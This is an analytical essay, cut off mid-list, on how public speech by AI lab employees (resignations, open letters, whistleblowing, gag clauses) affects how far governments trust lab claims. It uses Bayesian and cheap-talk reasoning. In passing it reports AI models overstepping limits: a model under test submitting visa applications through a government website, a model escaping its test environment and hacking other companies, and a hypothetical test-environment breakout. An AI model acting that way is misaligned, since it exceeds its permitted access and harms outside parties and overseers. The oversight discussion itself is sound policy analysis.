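# How public speech by AI lab employees affects government trust in the labs

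## What governments need from AI labs, and how staff speak in public

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Governments are deciding how far to regulate these companies, and much of what officials know about the technology comes from the companies themselves. Officials also learn from the labs' employees, who post online, sign letters, resign with public statements, testify and report problems to the authorities. What employees say sometimes supports and sometimes contradicts their employer's account. Whether it makes officials trust a lab more or less depends on what the lab was asking them to believe.

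Regulators who doubt a claim about a car can buy one and test it, but the strongest AI models are often not for sale. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, in April 2026, it let only about 50 companies use it, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Labs also design and run many of their own safety tests and choose which results to publish. Many of their safety commitments are voluntary, so officials who rely on them depend on the labs' continued willingness to keep them.

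An episode from October 2026 illustrates this dependence. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing Axios, says that on October 8 Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form on the department's website in August, and one in May. A department official said that the agency had processed none of the applications and that its systems were unharmed. The department could presumably search its own records once it knew what to look for. But Anthropic also told the White House that the activity had stopped, which was presumably harder for the government to check because it concerned events inside the company.

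### What governments can check for themselves

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) within the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This matters because a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements after CAISI and its British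 counterpart examined their systems.

Outsiders see little of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about press reports that the administration had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked them to allow publication "to the extent possible".

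That same month, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a separate route for testing before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs security agencies to build a classified process for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer may also decline, since the order expressly creates no authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service says a dangerous model could go undetected if a major developer stays out, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the problem.

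The White House finalised the detailed framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders know about it mostly through unnamed people with knowledge of the White House's meetings. These people told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". They also said that officials had encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible instead of early-stage ones. By then, the lab has made most of its decisions about how to train the model, and its own staff may have been using it for some time.

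According to a policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the NSA helps write the classified benchmarks and also rules on which models meet them, with no independent body to catch mistakes, and developers cannot see what the tests contain. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models instead, so that nobody has to accept the results on "institutional faith". If the memo is right, Congress and the public have a trust problem with the government as well as with the labs.

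Officials have also pressured labs informally. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that the White House had no specific legal authority to block a release. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have harmed its relationship with the administration. Semafor reported that in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users. Semafor also called the reviews under the executive order "nominally voluntary".

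On October 9, after Anthropic's disclosure, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models. Axios first reported the demand in Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Even if the duty to report were well enforced, the government would still rely on companies to notice incidents and describe them fully. The labs' internal use of AI is even harder to see from outside. Later in October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta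 (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, described the plan as giving Washington a closer look at that work.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up after an international summit in 2023, tests the most advanced models for capabilities and misuse risk. It depends on companies to give it access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until Washington had made sure that American systems were secure, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. By October 11 the Telegraph was reporting that Washington had dropped the request,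 according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). During those few weeks, the institute's access to the newest American models depended on decisions by the companies and the US government.

The European Commission has firmer legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the European Union AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so it is debatable how far the Commission can look into a lab's unreleased work.

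A government in late 2026 could learn a good deal about what a nearly finished model could do, especially in cybersecurity, but much less about how a lab ran its own tests, what early models did inside the company, or whether managers overrode a warning. Employees are often the only people outside management who know these things.

### Policy credibility

Policy credibility is how much officials believe a lab's factual claims, its promises and its stated motives for its policy advice. An official can believe some of these and doubt others, and different evidence is relevant to each.

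When a lab says "This model passed our tests," the claim is already true or false, and someone with the model and the test records could check it. CAISI or the British institute can sometimes run a similar test. An employee who was present for the testing may know that the lab ran the test badly, or ran it five times and reported the best result.

When a lab says "We will stop at this threshold," it is making a promise about something governments can't yet inspect. The promise's worth depends on whether the lab's leaders will still want to keep it when doing so hurts the company, and on whether anyone can make them. OpenAI came close to making such a promise in a statement of principles in spring 2026. According to Transformer's summary, the company expects to pause development at some point to work with governments on unsolved safety problems. An official could believe that OpenAI's leaders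 were sincere and still doubt that they would pause with a competitor close behind. Staff can help mostly by describing the company's record, such as whether it kept earlier commitments and gave the responsible teams the people and computing power they needed.

When a lab says it wants a rule because of the danger, it is making a claim about its own motives, and American officials have doubted labs on this point more openly than on any other. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, spoke of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means that a regulated company shapes the rules to its own advantage. Even if this accusation is fair, a company can want a rule because it would hurt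 smaller rivals and still be right about the risk. By using the word "fearmongering", Sacks also implied that the claims of danger are inflated. People can easily move from doubting a lab's motives to doubting its facts without any new evidence.

Platformer's quotations from Vance and Sacks both predate Mythos, and in May 2026 it described how far the administration had moved since then. Officials who had mocked safety concerns were now considering government review of new models, and the column credits Mythos with the change. The column's writer discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic. NSA staff were testing Mythos themselves and were reportedly impressed by how quickly it found security flaws. They believed in the model's abilities at least partly because they had tried it and didn't need to take Anthropic's word for them, so the administration's shift was not simply a gain in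 Anthropic's credibility. Credibility matters most for claims that officials cannot test themselves.

Credibility also differs from goodwill, which is how favourably a government treats a lab. In the same weeks of 2026, the administration was defending in court its designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", a penalty that arose from a contract dispute with the Pentagon, while working to get Mythos to more government agencies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "an ideological lunatic". Officials clearly disliked the company but took its model seriously. A government may also favour a lab that is obliging or politically close to it, yet privately discount its safety reports. A lost contract or an insult is therefore poor evidence that officials have stopped believing what a lab tells them.

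Popularity with the public is also different from government trust. Platformer noted a backlash against data centres that was putting the administration at odds with its own voters. Such anger can push elected officials to act against AI companies without changing what they think of any test result. A staff member's warning can also alarm voters, who then press their representatives. The speech then affects policy, but perhaps not by changing anyone's trust in the lab.

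### The forms of staff speech

Staff speech means any statement that reaches the public or the authorities from a current or former employee who is not speaking for the company. It takes several forms:

- A social media post comes from an employee's own account and may be anything from a considered argument to a passing complaint.
- A resignation statement gives a departing employee's reasons for leaving, as Jacob Coxon's did when the researcher left Anthropic in September 2026.
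- An open letter puts many names to one demand, as more than 1,100 employees of AI companies did in *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.
- Testimony answers questions from legislators or a court, often under oath, so that a deliberate lie can be a crime.
- A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids the employer to punish the reporter.
- An anonymous remark to a reporter reaches officials second-hand, from a speaker whose job and access they usually cannot check.
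- A leaked memo is an internal document that someone passes out of the company, and its author may have written it only for colleagues.
- A court brief puts employees' views before a judge, sometimes in a lawsuit to which they are not parties.

A whistleblower is best defined as an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to people able to act on it, and not everyone on this list fits that definition. An engineer who posts that the industry is moving too fast is voicing an opinion. The same engineer would be a whistleblower if they gave a regulator the log of a failed safety test that the company had reported as passed. The regulator could then check the company's claim against the log.

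A public statement by a lab employee can make an official trust some of the lab's claims more and others less. Labs often tell governments both that advanced AI is dangerous and that they are managing the danger. Suppose a safety researcher says publicly that a new model twice broke out of its test environment, and that managers gave the team four days to fix the problem before launch. An official who had suspected the lab of exaggerating its models' abilities to win attention now has a reason to take its warnings more seriously, but the four-day deadline is a reason to take its assurances less seriously. Describing the effect on "trust in the lab" therefore requires at least two measures, one for trust in its warnings and one for trust in its assurances.

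The effect on beliefs about motive is harder to predict. If the danger is real, a lab that asks for regulation looks somewhat less like a company inventing a threat for profit. But if the lab launched anyway, the official may wonder why it wants rules for everyone when it would not voluntarily wait another week. The company may fear losing ground if it alone slows down, or it may favour rules that would burden it little. The researcher's statement does not show which explanation is right. An official who already regards lab employees as part of what Sacks called a "doomer industrial complex" may see the statement as part of the same campaign, and believe neither the company nor the researcher any more than before.

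## When a staff statement is evidence

An official who hears an engineer contradict a lab's safety report has to decide how much to believe the engineer. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to think about this. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. In the odds form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), the rule is:

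posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the official's odds that a claim is true before hearing the statement supporting it, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab's risk report hides a serious problem. An engineer at the lab then says publicly that it does, and the official judges that the engineer is three times as likely to say so if the problem exists as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the new chance, 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%. If a second engineer found the problem separately and says the same thing, the official can multiply the odds by three again, to 2.25, which is a chance of about 69%. But if the second engineer only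 read the first one's post and repeated it, that repetition might be just 1.3 times as likely if the problem is real as if it isn't, and the chance would rise from 43% to about 49%.

Only the ratio matters here, and not how often people speak up. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, uses the same starting odds for a medical test that comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. An engineer who would go public 9% of the time if there were a problem, and 3% of the time if there weren't, is as informative as that test once they have gone public. (Their silence would mean very little, since they would probably keep quiet either way.)

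A ratio of three does not mean that the claim is 75% likely to be true. That is the right answer only for an official who began at 50%. Officials who start from different places will end in different places, even if they agree completely about how reliable the engineer is:

| Chance before anyone speaks | After one engineer | After a second, independent engineer | After a second engineer who repeats the first |
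|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 16% | 7% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% | 49% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 80% |

Ignoring how likely a claim was before the evidence is a common mistake in court, called the base rate fallacy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, blood at a crime scene matches the defendant, and 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence. If the chance that the blood was the defendant's was 1% before the test, the match raises it to only about 17%. Someone who ignored the 1% might wrongly conclude that the chance is 95%.

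Nobody has measured these ratios for lab engineers, so an official using the formula would have to guess them. Many legal scholars reject using such calculations at trial, partly because the inputs are hard to assess. The formula is still useful because it makes the official ask how likely this person would be to say this if it were false. The answer depends mainly on what access the speaker has, what they risk by speaking, how independent they are, how specific the statement is, and how the official came to hear from this speaker rather than someone else.

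### Access

A speaker has access if they saw what they describe. A researcher who ran a safety test is unlikely to be mistaken about whether the model failed it. A colleague who heard about the test at lunch could easily have misunderstood. The colleague is therefore more likely than the researcher to say the model failed when it passed, so the likelihood ratio of the colleague's statement is lower.

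A staff statement is harder to judge when the speaker saw only part of what happened. Suppose an infrastructure engineer sees in the computing logs that the lab ran a test five times. The published report gives one result, so the engineer accuses the lab of reporting the best of five. An official should believe the engineer about the number of runs but treat the accusation as a guess, because four of the runs may have crashed before producing a score, and the logs might not show that.

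A job at a lab doesn't give someone access to everything in it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. A person in that job presumably knows a lot about how fast the companies are moving, but may know much less about how a safety team handled a particular test.

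### Cost

People generally take a statement more seriously if the speaker gave something up to make it. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when this is reasonable, using education as an example. An employer can't tell which applicants are productive but can see how much education they have. There are two kinds of applicant, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. A unit of education costs the less productive kind 1 and the more productive kind 0.5, because the more productive applicants find studying easier.

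Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. Getting the education raises an applicant's pay by 1. It would cost a less productive applicant 1.5, so they don't get it. It costs a more productive applicant 0.75, so they do. The employer's assumption that educated applicants are more productive is therefore correct, even though education in this model doesn't make anyone more productive. The same thing happens with any threshold between 1 and 2.

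Education works as a signal because it is a greater burden for some people than for others. If the burden were the same for everyone, everyone would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it. A burdensome signal is therefore informative only if the burden is greater, relative to what the person gains, for the people the employer wants to screen out.

An employee who publicly accuses their lab may lose their job, their friends at work and sometimes their equity. Someone who believes the lab is hiding something dangerous might accept these losses, but someone who only wanted attention usually would not. This makes the accusation a costly signal, which is a statement or act whose consequences would deter someone who did not believe it.

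Suppose a researcher resigns with a dramatic warning and starts a better-paid job at a rival lab the next month. The resignation may look like a sacrifice, but a researcher who didn't believe the warning could have profited from the same move. The researcher may be completely honest, but the resignation is little evidence of that. An official should ask what the speaker would have lost by making the statement insincerely.

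Offering to make a sacrifice is also weaker evidence than making one. In September 2026 Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, replied to people who thought the fear of AI was marketing. Thomas offered to "burn my equity to the ground" if that made survival even 1% likelier. Zeteo asked whether Thomas and colleagues would do so when Anthropic's planned stock market listing brings in billions. Thomas may well have meant it, but writing the post didn't require giving up any equity, so someone who didn't mean it could have written the same words.

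### When talk is cheap

Economists call statements cheap talk when they carry no direct penalty for the speaker, whether or not they are true. Most posts by lab employees are fairly close to this. Cheap talk can still be informative, and Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that it can convey more when the speaker and listener want similar things.

*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), has a version of their model that is simple enough to work through. Suppose the danger from an AI model is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The official wants the strictness of the rules to match the danger exactly. An employee knows the danger but is more cautious, and wants rules that are 0.1 stricter.

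The employee can't credibly report an exact number. If the official believed such reports, the employee would add 0.1 to each one. The official would learn to discount them, which would give the employee a reason to exaggerate more. But the employee can credibly say "low" or "high" if both understand "low" to mean below 0.3. The official then sets the rules at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the true danger is 0.2, the employee would like rules at 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the employee has no reason to lie.

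The official gets only rough information from the employee's statement. The range that counts as "low" shrinks as the employee's aims move further from the official's. If the employee wants rules at least 0.25 stricter than the official does, the employee would always say "high", and the official learns nothing from the word. The same is true of a campaigner who wants a ban whatever the facts are. Even people with identical aims can fail to communicate, because an official who has decided to ignore lab employees gives them no reason to choose their words carefully.

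A biased speaker can still be believable on some questions. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and doesn't care which one the customer buys. The seller can't credibly say that both are excellent, but can credibly say which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, an employee who wants regulation regardless of the evidence may be a good source on whether a model is more dangerous in biology or in hacking, as long as they would be equally happy with rules on either.

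Earlier work showed that speakers can convey more if they are able to destroy some of their own money as they speak. Building on this in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik (2005) proved that as the amount available to burn shrinks towards zero, the possible outcomes approach those of plain cheap talk, so a token sacrifice should change little.

### Sincere is not the same as correct

When employees give something up to make a statement, that is evidence that they believe it, but they can still be wrong. Suppose engineers who look into a lab's risk report have a 60% chance of believing that it hides a problem if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If every engineer says what they believe, an accusation is three times as likely when the report hides a problem as when it doesn't.

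Suppose that half of the engineers would make the accusation anyway, perhaps because they dislike the company. The chance of an accusation would then be 80% if the problem exists and 60% if it doesn't. The ratio would fall to about 1.3, so the official who began at 20% should move only to 25%. If speaking had consequences serious enough to silence the insincere half, the ratio would return to three and the official could move to 43%.

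A larger sacrifice would not help, though, because an engineer who gave up ten times as much money would be no better at reading the risk report. The ratio would rise above three only if the engineer made fewer mistakes, which depends on access and skill. People have given up careers for false beliefs, so an official who is moved by a resignation can reasonably conclude that the person was sincere and still want to see the test results.

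### Independence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a non-expert can choose between experts, and shows that counting how many are on each side sometimes doesn't help at all. When two people make the same claim, the combined likelihood ratio is the first person's ratio multiplied by a ratio for the second person. The second ratio is the chance that the second person would agree with the first if the claim is true, divided by the chance that they would agree if it is false.

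A blind follower agrees every time, so the second ratio is one and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also one for someone who repeats a colleague's true and false claims equally often, say 40% of the time. In the example with the ratio of 1.3, the second engineer might repeat a true accusation 65% of the time and a false one 50% of the time.

A second speaker adds more if they would have noticed that the first was wrong, for example because they ran their own test or checked the first speaker's reasoning. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about speakers who aren't independent is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even repetition can be informative when the second speaker chooses carefully whom to repeat. An engineer who knows which colleagues tend to exaggerate, and passes on only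 what the others say, is doing some useful checking.

Treating connected events as independent can lead to serious errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the British trial of Sally Clark, who was accused of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician testified that the chance of one natural infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and multiplied that number by itself to get about 1 in 73 million for two. But the boys had the same parents and home, either of which could have made both deaths more likely. The jury convicted Clark, and a court later overturned the verdict. An official who counted ten signatures on a letter as ten independent statements, each with a likelihood ratio of three, would multiply the odds by 59,049. If the signatories all relied on one colleague's account, the correct multiplier might be close to three.

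Suppose two researchers attend the same meeting and see a slide saying that a model failed a safety test. They leave the company separately, never speak to each other again, and both describe the slide. They are independent witnesses to the slide, so an official can be fairly sure it existed. But if the person who made the slide misread the test, both researchers are wrong about the result.

Speakers can also depend on people with an interest in the answer, such as a rival about to hire them, a campaign group that funds them, or their employer. Goldman points out that interests can distort even a sincere expert's opinions. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may not be bias, because the companies might have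 been testing better drugs. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reviews work on government consultations, which similarly finds that the type and source of evidence can depend on the interests of those who supply it.

A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's known leaning. If a safety researcher who has spent years warning about AI says a particular model is harmless, an official has good reason to believe it. The same is true when an employee with a lot of company stock says the product is unsafe. An employee's praise for their own lab's safety work is weaker evidence, since they would have much the same incentive to offer it if the work were poor.

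### Specificity

A specific statement is one that somebody could check. If an employee wrote, "The lab stopped the biology test after two hours and reported it as complete", an official could ask for the log. Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly", but no single record would settle that, because people disagree about what counts as responsible. Specific claims are usually riskier to invent because a check could expose them.

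As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, economic models of cheap talk assume that a speaker can lie freely, while models of verifiable disclosure assume that a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Real situations often fall between the two, as with testimony under oath, where lying is possible but risky.

A staff statement can be accurate in every detail and still mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a former employee publishes an email in which a manager tells the safety team to finish by Friday, and anyone can confirm that the email is real. The employee might not publish the next email, in which the manager gives the team another month. An official should accept the first email as genuine but still ask for the rest of the conversation.

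When a specific claim is hard to check because the evidence is secret or too technical, an official can watch how the lab responds. Goldman suggests that if one expert keeps answering the other's points and the other never manages a reply, a listener who can't follow the details still has some evidence about who knows more. This evidence is weak because practised debaters can look better informed than they are. A lab may also have a legitimate reason not to answer, for example if a full reply would explain how to get around its safeguards.

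### Selection

Officials hear from the lab employees who chose to speak and whom a reporter, campaigner or committee then noticed. These employees aren't a random sample, so a statement can be much weaker evidence than it looks.

Suppose each employee has a 3% chance of raising a public alarm if there is a serious problem, and a 1% chance of raising a false one if there isn't. If an official picks one engineer in advance, that engineer is three times as likely to raise the alarm when the problem is real as when it isn't. Now suppose the official learns only that somebody at the lab has raised the alarm. In a team of ten people who decide separately, the chance of at least one alarm is about 26% with a real problem and just under 10% without one, a ratio of about 2.7. In a company of 1,000 people, at least one alarm is almost certain in both cases, so the official learns almost nothing. The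 number of people who raised the alarm would be more useful, since the official should expect about 30 if the problem is real and about 10 if it isn't.

Hiring also affects who is there to speak. If a lab recruited its safety team mostly from people who already feared advanced AI, a survey would probably find that most of the team was frightened, even if nothing at the lab had alarmed them. That finding would be weak evidence about the lab. It would be stronger evidence if people who had joined without much worry became frightened after a year of seeing the work. A survey can also understate concern, because people who think the work is too dangerous may refuse to join, and many who come to think so leave.

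Reporters choose whom to include, too. Zeteo's article collected nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, who had spoken up within about 72 hours. It is good evidence that some researchers and executives are alarmed, including senior ones. It can't show what proportion of their colleagues agree, because it included only people sounding the alarm. Contracts, company rules and fear of punishment keep other employees quiet, which makes that proportion even harder to estimate.

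### Facts inside a lab and forecasts about AI

The posts that followed Coxon's resignation mixed different kinds of claim. Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. This is testimony about what colleagues think, and Coxon was well placed to know, having worked with such people at two labs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems behave as intended), replied that Coxon was right about this. So did Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the belief "a common sentiment amongst my peers".

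These speakers weren't fully independent, since they were responding to the same posts and might not have spoken otherwise. But they worked at several companies, and each had their own colleagues to draw on. An official who had thought the fear was invented for publicity should probably have changed their mind after reading these statements. Even sincere warnings could still be useful to the companies. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can double as advertising for the technology's power.

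Hubinger also put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within the next decade. Working at a lab is less of an advantage in making a forecast like this. Hubinger can presumably see unreleased models and research plans that outsiders can't, but the forecast also depends on what governments and rival companies do, and on future discoveries. Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, found the pace of progress "frankly terrifying" but didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction.

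Outsiders dispute how much this kind of forecast is worth. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. If Ball is right, agreement among insiders may reflect a shared culture more than separate judgements. Goldman regards bias across a whole field as especially hard for outsiders to detect, because the experts they would ask may share it. But people who build the systems may notice a real danger early, and they may agree because the evidence is good. Experts do disagree, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 of them, including safety researchers, academics and people in industry, to find out why.

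Track records can help officials judge employees' forecasts. In Goldman's example, a novice can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in advance, but can see whether the eclipse happens. An official could similarly check what an employee predicted two years ago about the tasks AI would be able to do by now. A good record is a reason to listen to that employee's next forecast about capabilities. It is less of a reason to believe a forecast of extinction, which involves different questions and which nobody could usefully check afterwards.

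Hubinger's third claim was that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. This is partly a fact about the company, which the person in charge of the relevant research should know. But it is also partly a technical judgement, because other researchers might disagree about whether a document counts as a plan to solve the problem. An official could accept that the head of the research doesn't think there is a plan, and ask Anthropic what it does have.

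### Experiments on who gives the warning

It is unclear whether officials weigh staff statements this way. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment comparing how officials or the public react to the same AI warning from a lab employee and from someone else. The nearest studies vary the message or use other kinds of speaker.

Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination, or about benefits. Participants were much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. The experiments varied the content of the headlines but not the speaker, so they can't show whether an insider would have been more persuasive.

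*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) compared warning labels on misinformation in an experiment with 2,049 participants. The labels came from a social media platform, other users, fact checkers or an AI system. All four reduced trust in false information, and the AI labels worked slightly better than the rest. Their advantage was clear among people with little trust in news organisations but absent among people with a lot. If warnings about AI work similarly, the same employee could persuade one official and not another, depending on what each already thinks of labs. But a label on a news post is very different from an employee's accusation, and Horne's participants were not making policy.

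Trust in a type of speaker seems to have little to do with how often that speaker appears in the media. The communications firm CARMA analyzed media coverage of AI and found that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators but were among the least trusted sources, while academics were the most trusted. This is a reason to expect that people would trust an employee and their boss differently, though it doesn't show which they would trust more.

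The closest test involving AI labs is in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In July and August 2026 the firm played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions as they listened. The first message was that catastrophic risk was worth worrying about because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

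For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. The firm reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Listeners who had regarded the danger as conjecture now had an example of it. The firm also changed other parts of the script, did not assign people to the two versions at random, and gave no sample size in its summary, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result fits the theory. A listener who distrusts AI executives can dismiss their opinions as self-interested, but it is harder to dismiss an incident that other people can confirm.

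## Gag clauses, company speech rules and what silence shows

Most employees of frontier labs never criticise their employer in public. This should reassure officials only if staff are free to speak, because then anyone who had seen something dangerous would presumably mention it.

Bayes' rule applies to silence as it does to speech. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab is hiding a serious problem, a 60% chance that an employee will speak up if it is, and a 20% chance that an employee will raise a false alarm if it isn't. The chance of silence is then 40% with a problem and 80% without one, a likelihood ratio of one half. If nobody speaks, the official's odds that the lab is hiding a problem fall from 0.25 to 0.125, which lowers the probability from 20% to about 11%.

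Now suppose that all the staff have signed contracts forbidding criticism, and that the chance of somebody speaking up drops to 5% if there is a problem and 2% if there isn't. Silence is then almost certain either way, at 95% and 98%, so the official learns almost nothing from it. The official's estimate of the chance of a problem falls only from 20% to about 19.5%.

An accusation made despite a gag clause is still useful evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 2.5, compared with 3 when staff are free to speak, and it would raise the official's suspicion to about 38%. But the official will rarely hear one, because the gag clause cuts the overall chance that anyone speaks from 28% to less than 3%.

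A secret gag misleads officials more than a known one. An official who wrongly believed the staff were free to speak would lower the suspicion to 11%, when the correct figure was 19.5%. An official who thought a gag was as likely as not would put it at about 16%. These percentages are invented, but officials who are reassured by silence are relying on an estimate of this kind, whether or not they write it down.

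### OpenAI's exit papers

For years, OpenAI's exit papers for departing employees included a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company for life. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2024), people who broke it risked losing all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. The papers also barred them from revealing that the clause existed, so before May 2024 an official had no way of knowing that a contract might be keeping OpenAI's former staff silent.

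Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the safety of advanced AI, joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He refused to sign the exit papers, even though refusing put his equity at risk, and later described them to Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist whose reporting that May made the terms public. Documents Piper obtained show that OpenAI gave a departing employee seven days to sign, although the original contract allowed 60.

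The refusal was a costly signal that Kokotajlo wanted to be free to criticise the company. It also led to the discovery of the contracts, which outsiders could then read for themselves, but it wasn't evidence of any particular safety problem.

OpenAI changed course within days. It told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the clause from its standard departure papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them.

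A weaker form of pressure remained. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so former employees who wanted to sell generally had to wait for a sale that the company organised. Piper reported that OpenAI had also threatened to exclude people from these sales. A former employee with unsold shares might still have hesitated to annoy the company, even after receiving the letter. Silence that comes from fear of punishment rather than a rule is called a chilling effect.

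Outsiders also struggled to tell which former employees were free to speak. Only a handful said publicly that OpenAI had released them. Most of the others had probably received the same letter and seen no reason to announce it, but outsiders couldn't distinguish them from anyone who hadn't received one. This mattered because some former employees had gone into AI policy or model evaluation, where officials might rely on their judgement of OpenAI. Some people suggested at the time that former staff could post a dated statement that they were under no secret agreement, and take it down if they ever signed one.

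After the discovery, officials who had taken the earlier silence of OpenAI's former employees as a good sign should also have given up most of that reassurance, moving their estimate from something like 11% back towards 19.5%. The clause itself would be evidence that the company had been hiding a danger only if labs with something to hide were more likely to use such clauses, and plenty of companies routinely put them in severance agreements.

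### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the affair reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. A lawyer for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers had written to its chair, Gary Gensler, on July 1, as described in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter accompanied a formal complaint about OpenAI's employment contracts. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists the four alleged violations:

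- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about violations of securities law.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
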